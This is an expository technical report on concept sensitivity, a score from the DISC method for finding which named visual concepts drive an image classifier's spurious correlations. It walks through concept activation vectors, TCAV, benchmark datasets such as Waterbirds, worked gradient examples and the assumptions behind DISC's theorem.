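# Concept sensitivity: measuring which visual concepts drive an image classifier's spurious correlations

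## Spurious correlations and how a visual concept is located in a classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into fixed classes, such as "cat" and "dog", after training on labelled photographs. If most of the cats in the training photographs are lying on beds, the classifier can learn to call any animal on a bed a cat. It then does well on similar photographs but fails on a dog on a bed or a cat on a desk. Concept sensitivity is a score for finding what a classifier relies on without good reason when it predicts a given class, among visual properties that people can name, such as beds, stripes or water. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score as part of a training method called DISC.

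The problem also occurs outside pet photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects cases in which a network predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner, "wolf" from snow, and pneumonia from X-ray markers that differed between hospitals. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to signals unrelated to the sums. Average accuracy seldom reveals the problem, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and have the same tags.

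### What makes a cue spurious

A *concept* here is a visual property that people can name and illustrate with a set of example images. Wu and colleagues call a concept spurious for a class if it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine the label. For example, a bed is a spurious concept for the class "cat" if many of the training pictures of cats were taken in bedrooms. The animal's shape does determine the label, so it is a causal feature, which their DISC paper also calls "invariant".

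So far this is close to the statistician's definition, under which a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. For practical purposes, Wu and colleagues adopt a second definition, under which an attribute is spurious if its presence correlates with the label in some subsets of the data but not in others. Some correlations are spurious under only one of these definitions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the correlation is steady enough that a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. Moonlight is therefore a spurious cue by the first definition but not by the second. Machine-learning researchers mostly seem untroubled by this difference. Very few of the 65 papers that Bell and Wang coded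 in their first round used a formal causal definition; researchers tended to judge a correlation by what it did, such as whether it carried over to new data. The difference matters for concept sensitivity because the score is a variance across subsets of the data, which bears on causes only if unstable features and non-causal features are the same.

Whether a concept is causal for the label is a fact about cats and beds. Whether a particular classifier uses the concept is a fact about that classifier, and people often run the two together. *Reliance* is the name for the latter: how much the model's output changes when somebody adds the concept to an image, or removes it, and leaves all else as it was. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, write it as a difference of two averages:

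CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image rather than selecting images that already contain it. In their example, cars and bicycles appear together in a dataset with a correlation of 0.8. A powerful enough classifier, trained on diverse enough photographs, may still recognise bicycles from the bicycles themselves. If so, editing out the cars barely changes its output for "bicycle", and its reliance on cars is near zero even though the correlation in the data is strong and spurious.

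So a spurious concept can be harmless if the classifier does not use it. The cat classifier does use the bed, so that correlation is worth repairing. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by neglecting features it should use. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) cites an earlier finding that skin-lesion networks neglected clinically meaningful features of the lesion. Inspecting a network can show, at best, which concepts it uses. Determining which of them are causal requires outside knowledge or an assumption. DISC relies on the assumption that causal features behave alike in every subset of the data and spurious ones do not.

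Directly measuring a classifier's reliance on a concept means editing photographs, and some edits are hard. Goyal and colleagues note that to measure the effect of the concept "male" on a "doctor" classifier, the ideal edit would replace every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and pose. They instead use a generative model to produce approximate pairs. Concept vectors avoid editing photographs by making the change inside the network, which requires some idea of what the network represents internally.

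### From a photograph to a score

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, called its *activations*. The list that enters the last layer is the *embedding*, which is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long in an image network. For each class, the last layer, called the *linear head*, multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the products (usually with a constant, omitted here). The sum is the class's *logit*, a raw score with no upper or lower limit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

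Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and a photograph of a dog on a bed has the embedding (2, 1). If the weights are (0.5, 1.5) for "cat" and (1, −0.5) for "dog", the cat logit is 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5 and the dog logit is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The softmax gives "cat" a probability of 73%, so the classifier mislabels the dog as a cat.

The *loss* measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which here is −ln(0.27), or about 1.3. If the animal had been a cat, the loss for the same output would have been only about 0.3. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of images and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. *Ordinary training*, which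 the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), aims only to lower the average loss over the training set. This target does not distinguish between evidence from the cat and evidence from the bed, so if attending to beds lowers the loss, training moves the weights in that direction.

One can also take the gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding. For each number in the embedding, it gives the rate at which the cat logit would rise if that number rose slightly. In the two-number example, it is the list of cat weights, (0.5, 1.5). TCAV, an older concept measure, uses this kind of gradient. Although the two scores have nearly the same name, concept sensitivity uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the linear head.

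### A concept as a direction

No single number in an embedding stands for "bed". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed looking for a direction instead, as part of a method they called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. DISC takes its concept vectors from there. An analyst builds a *concept activation vector*, or CAV, in four steps:

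1. Collect positive images that show the concept and negative images that do not. Kim and colleagues used random photographs as negatives, and for one class they made do with 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine. Wu and colleagues use 150 positives and 150 negatives, all synthetic, and draw the negatives from the other entries in their *concept bank*, a list of candidate concepts with example images for each.
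2. Run all the images through the trained network and record the activations at one layer. TCAV works at any layer; DISC uses the embedding.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It finds a flat boundary between them: a line if the activations have two numbers, a plane if they have three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent beyond that.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the positive side. This is the CAV, and for TCAV the analyst scales it to length 1.

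The network stays unchanged, and the concept need not be one of its classes or be labeled in its training data.

There are several ways to do the third step. The simplest skips the classifier and subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. If bed images average (4, 5) in the two-number embedding and other images average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Wu and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest margin between the two sets. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods on three more recent vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and found that the support vector machine separated concepts best.

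The procedure returns a vector whatever images go in, so having a CAV proves little. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the linear classifier is usually 80 to 95% accurate, and that a vector meant for "striped" may also encode "red". The paper also distinguishes between whether a network represents a concept and whether its prediction uses it. An accurate CAV shows only that the network represents the concept. For example, if a head had cat weights (0.8, −0.6), moving the embedding along the bed direction (0.6, 0.8) would not change the cat score, however clearly the embedding recorded the bed, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

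### Directional sensitivity and the TCAV score

To find out about use, Kim and colleagues take a tiny step along the CAV and see what happens to the logit. Let a be the activations of image x at the chosen layer, v the CAV, and h_k the rest of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class k. The *directional sensitivity* of class k to the concept, for that image, is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h_k(a + εv) − h_k(a) ] / ε = ∇h_k(a) · v

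The right-hand side is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. Kim and colleagues call this "conceptual sensitivity", but this report uses "directional sensitivity" to avoid confusion with the DISC score. For the dog on the bed, the directional sensitivity of "cat" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.5, and that of "dog" is 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Adding one unit of "bed" to the embedding would raise the cat logit from 2.5 to 4.0 and the dog logit from 1.5 to 1.7, increasing the probability of "cat" from 73% to 91%.

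Directional sensitivity is measured for one image. The *TCAV score* summarises a class as the fraction of its images whose directional sensitivity is positive. For example, if five zebra photographs have sensitivities to "striped" of 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.1, four are positive and the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign, so the photograph at 0.05 counts as much as the one at 1.2. A class whose images all had a sensitivity of 0.01 would score 1.0, even though the classifier barely responds to stripes in them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude.

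TCAV includes a significance test because even a random set of images yields a CAV. The test trains the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random negatives, and keeps the concept only if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average TCAV score is 0.5. On GoogLeNet and Inception V3, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The test also rejected a "dotted" CAV that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

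At the embedding, where DISC operates, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The head is linear, so the gradient of a logit is the same for every image, and so is the directional sensitivity. Intermediate scores are possible only at earlier layers, where the logit is a nonlinear function of the activations.

A TCAV score may not show how much a classifier relies on a concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes TCAV as capturing an association between concept and prediction, and CaCE as capturing a causal relation. That description is a little harsh on TCAV, since a step along the concept vector does change the logit by the computed amount, but the vector may not isolate the concept. If two concepts occur together in the images, their CAVs can lie close together, and a step in the "bed" direction may also be a step in the "cat" direction. Part of the resulting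 rise in the cat logit would then have nothing to do with beds.

### Datasets with known cues

Testing whether a score finds spurious features requires images whose spurious features are already known. Much of the evidence on concept sensitivity comes from three such datasets. In Waterbirds and MetaShift, the spurious cue is a background or an accompanying object, and Wu and colleagues list the following counts.

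| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| MetaShift | Cat with sofa | 231 | 0 |
| MetaShift | Cat with bed | 380 | 0 |
| MetaShift | Dog with bench | 145 | 0 |
| MetaShift | Dog with bike | 367 | 0 |
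| MetaShift | Cat with shelf | 0 | 201 |
| MetaShift | Dog with shelf | 0 | 259 |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forest) from another. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly, but would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. To detect this kind of failure, researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where the model does worst. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average can be this high because it weights each group by its share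 of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about one percentage point.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts natural photographs from Visual Genome, an annotated collection, by class and context, giving 12,868 sets across 410 classes. The cat-and-dog task uses six of these sets, and *HSFM* (2026), a paper on robust classification, still used it with the same counts. The task has no dog-with-bed images in either training or testing. The test therefore measures how well a classifier performs without its familiar cues, which is slightly different from measuring whether a bed misleads it. Wu and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches 72.9% accuracy on average and 62.1% on the worse of the two shelf groups. In a harder version of the task, Liang and Zou kept the cats on sofas and beds and the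 training set at 400 images, but took the training dogs from contexts less and less like the test context. Accuracy on dogs with shelves fell from 84.4% to 24.0%, far below chance.

ISIC, the third dataset, consists of close-up photographs of skin lesions to be classified as benign or malignant. Bissoto and colleagues labelled 2,594 of them by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. The natural correlations between artefacts and diagnosis were modest, so they built "trap sets", dividing the images so that the correlations are strong in training and reversed in the test. The DISC experiments use these splits, with 1,826 training, 154 validation and 618 test images. Seven artefacts that can each be present or absent make 128 combinations, too many for worst-group accuracy on a test set of that size, so the usual measure is AUROC, the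 chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training gives 36.4%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because the artefacts the model has learned are now associated with the opposite diagnosis. Trap sets exaggerate the natural correlations, and a model that fails on them can still be of some use elsewhere. One network that Bissoto and colleagues trained on the trap sets scored 44.7% on the trap test and 72.2% on a separate atlas of skin lesions.

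## How concept sensitivity is calculated

A concept activation vector gives the direction of "bed" in a classifier's embedding. Wu and colleagues test whether beds are a spurious cue for cats by dividing the training photographs into a few subsets, called *environments*, and computing how far training on each one alone would push the class "cat" towards the bed direction. A concept gets a high sensitivity score if this push varies a lot between environments. The animal's shape should get a low score because cats have much the same shape in every environment.

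### The candidate concepts

DISC can identify only the concepts in its concept bank. Wu and colleagues built a bank of 224 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, nature, city, household and "others". It has five colours, such as "redness", and about fifty textures, such as "stripes" and "honeycombed". The "others" category contains animals (such as "cat" and "dog"), body parts (such as "paw" and "beak") and objects. For each concept, they generated 200 images with version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using the concept's name or its plural as the prompt. They used 150 of these images as the positive examples for the concept's CAV.

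Real photographs have correlations of their own, which is one reason to use synthetic images. In Broden, a collection of images annotated with visual concepts, Wu and colleagues noticed that pictures of trees very often had people in them. A vector trained on those pictures could easily mix "tree" with "person". People appeared much less often in the generated pictures of trees, though the generator may have biases that are harder to spot. Synthetic images are also easy to produce, and the code that Wu and colleagues released includes a script that lets users generate their own bank of images.

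For most datasets, DISC uses only part of the concept bank. The categories are picked by hand to suit what the photographs could plausibly show, and an automatic filter then drops concepts that seem irrelevant. MetaShift gets all six categories. Waterbirds gets colours, textures and nature. FMoW, a dataset of satellite photographs sorted by land use, gets the same three plus city, and ISIC gets only colours and textures. This is partly practical, because DISC later mixes concept images into the training images, and mixing a sofa into a satellite photograph would make little sense.

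The choice of categories also limits what a ranking can show. On MetaShift, the candidates include "cat", "ear" and "paw", at least before filtering, so the ranking can test whether the score wrongly puts the animal's own features at the top. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues left out the category containing "bird" and "beak". Apart from colours and textures that might describe plumage, nearly all the remaining candidates are scenery, so a top three made up of scenery is weaker evidence than it looks. On ISIC, the list has no entry for rulers, hair or ink, so DISC can at best identify a texture that resembles them.

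### Dividing the training data into environments

The environments need to differ in how strongly the spurious concept goes with the label, but nobody has labelled the photographs for beds. Wu and colleagues get round this with the help of a classifier that has had ordinary training. Even if that classifier wrongly relies on beds, its embedding can still keep cats on beds apart from other cats. The procedure has three steps:

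1. Run every training image through the ordinary classifier and record both the embedding and the prediction. Including the prediction helps to separate images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Within each class, sort the images into k clusters with a Gaussian mixture model. This treats the data as k overlapping bell-shaped clouds and assigns each image to the cloud it most probably came from.
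3. Join one cluster from each class, at random, to make an environment, and repeat until there are k environments.

The third step ensures that every environment has examples of every class. An environment containing only cat photographs would push the classifier towards predicting "cat" for any image, and almost any feature of those photographs would seem to be evidence of a cat.

Wu and colleagues choose k using the silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. They use two clusters per class for MetaShift and three for the other datasets. They suspect that with many more clusters, the sensitivity would start to pick out insignificant concepts. However, a variance of two or three numbers is a very rough statistic, and each number is itself an estimate.

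The quality of the environments depends on the clusters. On MetaShift, the clusters that Wu and colleagues plotted matched the true groups well (such as cats with sofas and cats with beds). On Waterbirds, the clusters captured only part of the background cue, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the very uneven group sizes. Only 56 of the 1,113 training waterbirds are on land, and a mixture model is unlikely to give so few images their own cluster.

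A separate, ordinary network divides the data into clusters once, before DISC training starts. The clusters are then randomly joined again in every epoch (each round of training). With two classes, there are only two ways to pair the clusters if each class has two, and six if each has three. The CAVs and gradients used in the score come from the current state of the model being examined, because training changes the embedding and an old "bed" direction may no longer fit.

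### From a gradient to a tendency score

For each environment G_j, Wu and colleagues compute what they call the environment gradient matrix:

M_j = ∇_ω E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with the average E over images x and labels y in G_j

Here ℓ is the loss and ω the weights of the linear head. The matrix M_j has one row for each class and one column for each number in the embedding. On MetaShift, where the network is a ResNet-50 with a 2,048-number embedding, M_j has 2 rows and 2,048 columns. The earlier layers stay fixed during this step.

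For the standard classification loss, the gradient has a simple form. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) sets out, one image's gradient with respect to the weights of class c is

(p_c − t_c) z

where z is the image's embedding, p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and t_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The difference p_c − t_c is the classifier's error. M_j averages these products over the environment.

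To find out how this bears on a concept, Wu and colleagues multiply the matrix by the concept's CAV, v_i. The product v_i · M_jᵀ has one number per class, and they call the number for the relevant class the *concept tendency score*. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the sign is easier to read if one reverses it. Written that way, the tendency score of class c is

average over G_j of (t_c − p_c)(v_i · z)

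The first factor is positive if the image belongs to class c and negative if it does not, and its size is the error. The second factor measures how far the image's embedding extends in the concept's direction. A positive score therefore means that training on this environment would tie the class more closely to the concept.

The photograph of the dog on the bed from the previous section has the embedding (2, 1), the bed direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 73%. The embedding extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units in the bed direction, and the error term for "cat" is 0 − 0.73, so the photograph contributes −1.46 to the cat class's tendency towards beds. If the animal had been a cat, the contribution would have been 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. The misclassified dog therefore reduces this tendency by 2.7 times as much as the correctly classified cat would increase it.

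An image that the classifier gets right with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the tendency score. For example, if the classifier assigns a probability of 99% to "cat" for an image of a cat on a bed, the image contributes 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The score therefore depends mainly on the images that the classifier still gets wrong or is unsure about.

### The dominant class and the variance

A concept has a tendency score for every class in every environment. To reduce these to a single number, Wu and colleagues first add up each class's scores over the environments and pick the class with the largest sum, y′_i. They describe it as the class that the concept dominates or is strongly associated with. Concept sensitivity is the variance of that class's scores:

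S_i = Var{ (v_i · M_jᵀ) for class y′_i, over j = 1, …, k }

A small example shows why concept sensitivity uses the variance rather than the average. Suppose the embedding has two numbers. The first is cat shape, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 1 if there is a bed in the picture and 0 otherwise. Half the images in each environment are cats and half are dogs. Every cat is on a bed in environment 1, no cat is on a bed in environment 2, and no dog is on a bed in either environment. The classifier is untrained and gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image. The CAVs are (1, 0) for shape and (0, 1) for bed.

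In environment 1, each cat has the embedding (1, 1) and an error term of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it contributes (0.5, 0.5) to the push on the cat weights. Each dog has the embedding (−1, 0) and an error term of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it contributes (0.5, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.25). In environment 2, each cat has the embedding (1, 0), so cats and dogs both contribute (0.5, 0), and the average is (0.5, 0).

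| Concept | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

Both concepts have "cat" as their dominant class. Ranking them by the mean would put shape first, which would be right for finding the better guide to cats. Ranking them by the variance puts bed first, because only the bed's usefulness depends on which photographs the classifier is given. If every cat in both environments had been on a bed, the variance would not have picked out the bed.

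With two environments, the variance is just a quarter of the squared difference between the two tendency scores. If m_1 and m_2 are the two pushes on the cat weights, then

S_i = ( v_i · (m_1 − m_2) )² / 4

In the example, m_1 − m_2 is (0, 0.25), so the bed's score is 0.25² / 4, or about 0.016. On MetaShift, which has two classes and two environments, the ranking in a given epoch therefore depends only on how well each concept's vector lines up with one direction, the difference between the environments' gradients. A vector that blends shape and bed, such as (0.6, 0.8), would still score 0.01.

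The score also depends on the CAV's length. Because the formula squares the CAV, doubling its length quadruples the score, so concepts can be compared only if all their vectors have been scaled alike. TCAV uses vectors of length 1. Wu and colleagues define theirs only as perpendicular to the boundary that the support vector machine finds, which allows any length.

To save computation, Wu and colleagues estimate each gradient from a small random batch of the environment's images. Chance differences between batches add to the variance of even a perfectly stable concept, which can change its score.

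The random joining of clusters can also affect the score. In the example, half the cats and half the dogs could instead be on beds, with each of the four kinds of photograph in its own cluster. If the draw puts both bed clusters in the same environment, the cats on beds and the dogs on beds offset each other, and the bed scores 0. If it puts them in different environments, the tendency scores for "cat" are 0.25 and −0.25 and the variance is about 0.06, four times as high as before, even though beds now carry no information about the label. Repeating the draw every epoch prevents one unlucky pairing from permanently determining the ranking, but a single epoch's score can still depend on that epoch's draw.

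### The sign of the gradient

The example used the direction in which training moves the weights. In Wu and colleagues' paper, the formula for M_j is the gradient of the loss, which points the opposite way, towards a higher loss. Using the formula as printed reverses the sign of every tendency score. The bed's scores become −0.25 and 0 for "cat" and 0.25 and 0 for "dog", so the rule for picking the dominant class assigns beds to dogs.

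This is almost certainly a slip in the notation. Wu and colleagues explain that if beds appear with cats in an environment, the updated decision boundary will align the bed direction with the "cat" output, which is true only of the downhill direction. In the proof of their theorem, they write M_j as the inputs multiplied by the label minus the prediction, which is the downhill direction for the squared loss they assume there. In their conference slides, they multiply the gradient by a constant λ whose value they don't give, and a negative λ would resolve the discrepancy. The published results also fit the downhill reading, since they list "bed" under cats and "bench" under dogs.

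Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula should still check the sign. With two classes, the error terms for "cat" and "dog" always add up to zero, so the two rows of M_j are negatives of each other. The variance is therefore the same for either class and either sign, and a sign error does not change the ranking of concepts for the whole task. It does change which class is identified as dominant. DISC uses the dominant class to select which photographs to alter, so with the wrong sign it would add beds to pictures of cats and strengthen the correlation it is meant to break.

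With three or more classes, reversing the sign also changes the sensitivity scores. Suppose the example also includes horses, never on beds, so that each class makes up a third of each environment, and the classifier gives each class a probability of 1/3. In environment 1, the bed's tendency score in the downhill direction is 2/9 for "cat" and −1/9 for each of the other two classes. In environment 2, it is 0 for all three. The dominant class is "cat", and the variance of its score across the environments is about 0.012. With the sign reversed, "dog" and "horse" tie for dominant class, and the variance for either is about 0.003, a quarter as much. The error would therefore matter most on a dataset with many classes, such as FMoW, which has 62.

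A newer method avoids the ambiguity by writing the downhill step into its definition. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for spurious concepts in a finished classifier with the help of its mistakes on a separate set of labelled images. For each mistake they take one step down the loss gradient, but they change the image's activations and leave the weights alone:

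a′ = a − d ∇_a ℓ

Here a is the image's activations and d is the size of the step. The method then checks which concepts the step added or removed. If correcting waterbirds mistaken for landbirds tends to add "sea", and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds tends to remove it, "sea" gets a high bias score for waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 out of 1 were mostly backgrounds. The method requires misclassified images but not environments.

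### Concept sensitivity and directional sensitivity

Concept sensitivity and TCAV's directional sensitivity both multiply a CAV by a gradient, and at the embedding concept sensitivity can be written in terms of directional sensitivity. Directional sensitivity there is w_c · v, the dot product of the class's weights and the CAV. One training step on environment j alone, with learning rate η, changes w_c by η times the negative gradient of the loss, so it changes w_c · v by η times the tendency score. The tendency score is therefore the change in directional sensitivity per unit of learning rate, and concept sensitivity is the variance of that score across environments.

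| | Directional sensitivity | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of | The class's logit | The loss |
| With respect to | The activations | The weights of the linear head |
| Uses the correct labels | No | Yes |
| Needs environments | No | Yes |
| Can be negative | Yes | No |
| Value for "bed" in the example | 0 | 0.016 |

The result in the last row arises because the classifier has learned nothing. All the weights in its head are zero, so it gives every image a probability of 0.5, and w_c · v is zero for any concept. This classifier does not rely on beds, yet its concept sensitivity for beds is positive, because training on one environment would make it use them and training on the other would not. In their slides, Wu and colleagues describe the tendency score as the "importance" of a concept for the classes in an environment, which is misleading if taken to mean importance in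 the classifier's present decisions.

Concept sensitivity can also be close to zero when the classifier relies on the concept. Suppose the cat weights in the example have grown to (3, 5) and the dog weights to (−3, −5). The classifier now gives at least 99.7% to the correct class on every training image. But it would give "cat" a probability of 98% for a dog on a bed, a combination that never occurred in training. Its directional sensitivity to beds is 5, so it does rely on them. Yet there is hardly any error left in either environment, so both tendency scores are practically zero and the concept sensitivity is below one trillionth. Real training need not reach this point. On ISIC, Wu and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of the three top concepts stayed high to the end of ordinary training. Still, a low score can mean either that the classifier ignores the concept or that it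 fits the training photographs so well that further training would change almost nothing.

The method of Vitry and colleagues also uses the loss, but it is closer to directional sensitivity in that it depends directly on the head's current weights. If only a linear head follows the activations, the loss gradient with respect to them is the sum of the class weights, each multiplied by the error for that class. If all the weights were zero, the gradient step would not change the activations, so no concept would be added or removed.

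Turning directional sensitivity into a TCAV score introduces weaknesses, because the score ignores magnitude and can only be 0 or 1 at the embedding. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved this restriction to 0 or 1, then compared scores at the embedding with scores at earlier layers. Across four architectures and five datasets, the scores mostly stayed close up to four layers back, with an average agreement above 0.75 out of 1. The score at the embedding can therefore be a fair approximation of scores at the last few layers.

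The score can also be unstable for concepts that hardly matter. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that the CAV varies a little with the choice of example images, and if the true directional sensitivity is near zero, that small variation can reverse its sign. At the embedding, the whole score then jumps between 0 and 1. Collecting more example images makes the vector steadier but does not necessarily stop the jumps. The usual remedy, averaging over many vectors, gives values in between. But an average of 0.8 at the embedding means that 80% of the vectors had a positive product with the class weights, which shows how consistent the vectors are but little about how much the classifier uses the concept. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, on which a directional sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

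Concept sensitivity takes account of magnitude, so a slight tilt in the CAV changes it only slightly as long as the dominant class stays the same.

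## What the theory proves and when a causal feature scores high

A high concept sensitivity shows that some environments push a class towards a concept more strongly than others do. This is evidence that the concept is spurious only if there is reason to think that causal features do not vary in the same way. Wu and colleagues offer an informal argument, taken from research on invariant learning, and a theorem about a simplified version of DISC.

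### Why a causal feature should be stable

The link between a causal feature and the label should be the same in every environment, while a spurious link can change. For example, an animal shaped like a cat is a cat in any room, but how often an animal on a bed is a cat depends on who took the photographs and where. A concept whose influence on a class varies a lot is therefore probably spurious.

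Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on this idea in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM), and Wu and colleagues cite it for the claim that causal concepts are stable. IRM looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, write the condition as

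P(Y | Φ(X), E = e) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e′) for all environments e and e′

Here Y is the label, Φ(X) is the set of features the network extracts from image X, and E is the environment. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the training loss. To compute the penalty, IRM multiplies the classifier's output by a constant of 1, takes the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that constant, and adds up the squared gradients. A later method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the loss across environments. Concept sensitivity combines a gradient for each environment, as in IRM, with a variance, as in V-REx, but Wu and colleagues use the result to rank concepts rather than as a penalty.

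A causal feature can have a high tendency score even when IRM's condition holds. The condition concerns how the label depends on all the causal features together, whereas the score averages the classifier's current errors, weighted by how strongly one concept is present. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow a causal feature to be more common in one environment than in another, and the errors can also differ between environments because the classifier is using beds. Either difference can give a causal feature a high score.

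### What Wu and colleagues prove

The theorem concerns two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, which one can think of as cats and dogs. Wu and colleagues assume that every image is a list of concept values:

causal concepts: x_inv = y · μ + noise

spurious concepts: x_spu = γ_y^(i) + noise

The vector μ holds the strength of each causal concept, which is the same in every environment. The vector γ_y^(i) has an entry for each spurious concept, equal to 1 if the concept is present for class y in environment i and 0 if it is not. All the noise is Gaussian. In the test data every γ is zero, so the spurious concepts are nothing but noise there. The classifier is linear, and it minimises the squared difference between its output and y. Wu and colleagues then make three groups of assumptions:

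1. No spurious concept occurs with both classes, and the presence of each one varies across environments by more than some positive constant, K₀.
2. As the number of causal concepts grows, the largest entry of μ shrinks to zero. The noise in the causal concepts stays within fixed bounds.
3. The number of training images grows much faster than the number of causal concepts, and the number of spurious concepts is fixed.

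Under these assumptions and with enough training images, DISC converges exponentially fast and, with probability approaching 1, makes fewer errors on the test data than ordinary training.

In the main step of the proof, Wu and colleagues argue that the sensitivity scores of causal concepts shrink to zero while those of spurious concepts stay above a constant. DISC therefore almost always picks a spurious concept to mix into the other class's images. This gives the classifier smaller weights on the spurious concepts than ordinary training would, and about the same weights on the causal ones. Since the spurious concepts only add noise to the test data, smaller weights on them lead to fewer errors.

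Wu and colleagues' proof leaves out the CAVs used in the real method, because it assumes that the network has already learned every concept well. It also takes the environments as given instead of analysing the clustering that produces them. The requirement that no spurious concept occurs with both classes holds for MetaShift but fails for Waterbirds, where both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds.

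The theorem depends heavily on two of its assumptions. One is that the presence of every spurious concept varies by more than K₀. The score is meant to detect this variation, so the theorem does not cover a spurious cue that is equally common everywhere.

The other is that every single causal concept has a vanishingly small signal. In the proof, apart from sampling error, the push towards the causal concepts in environment i is

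μ − (μμᵀ + Σ₁)μ_t − (γ_tᵀγ_y^(i)) · μ

where μ_t and γ_t are the classifier's current weights on the causal and spurious concepts, and Σ₁ is the covariance of the causal noise. The first two terms are the same in every environment. The last one is not, because γ_tᵀγ_y^(i) adds up the current weights of whichever spurious concepts are present in environment i. If the classifier already uses beds, it makes smaller errors on cats in an environment full of beds, and those cats push it less towards the cat's shape. So the causal concept's tendency score varies too. The variation disappears only because each entry of μ shrinks to zero. (At this step the printed proof cites only that the entries of μ are bounded, which would not be enough.)

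A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is one causal concept, of strength 1, and one spurious concept, which is present for cats in environment 1 and absent in environment 2. The classifier has a weight of 0.5 on the spurious concept and none on the causal one. The push towards the causal concept is then 0.5 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2, a variance of 0.0625. The push towards the spurious concept also differs by 0.5 between the environments, so the two concepts tie. With any larger weight on the spurious concept, the causal one scores higher. If 100 causal concepts of strength 0.1 replaced the single one, each would have a variance of only 0.0006, and the spurious concept would score much higher.

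Wu and colleagues describe the second assumption as requiring the contribution of causal concepts to be spread out. That may be reasonable for a cat's many raw features, but it is less reasonable for a concept bank with entries such as "cat" and "paw", each of which could be a strong signal by itself.

Apart from a constant, the push towards beds in an environment is the presence of beds multiplied by the average error that remains on that environment's cats. In their proof, Wu and colleagues also simplify the score of the spurious concepts to the variance of the presence alone. This is correct when all the weights are zero, but the score changes during training as the errors change.

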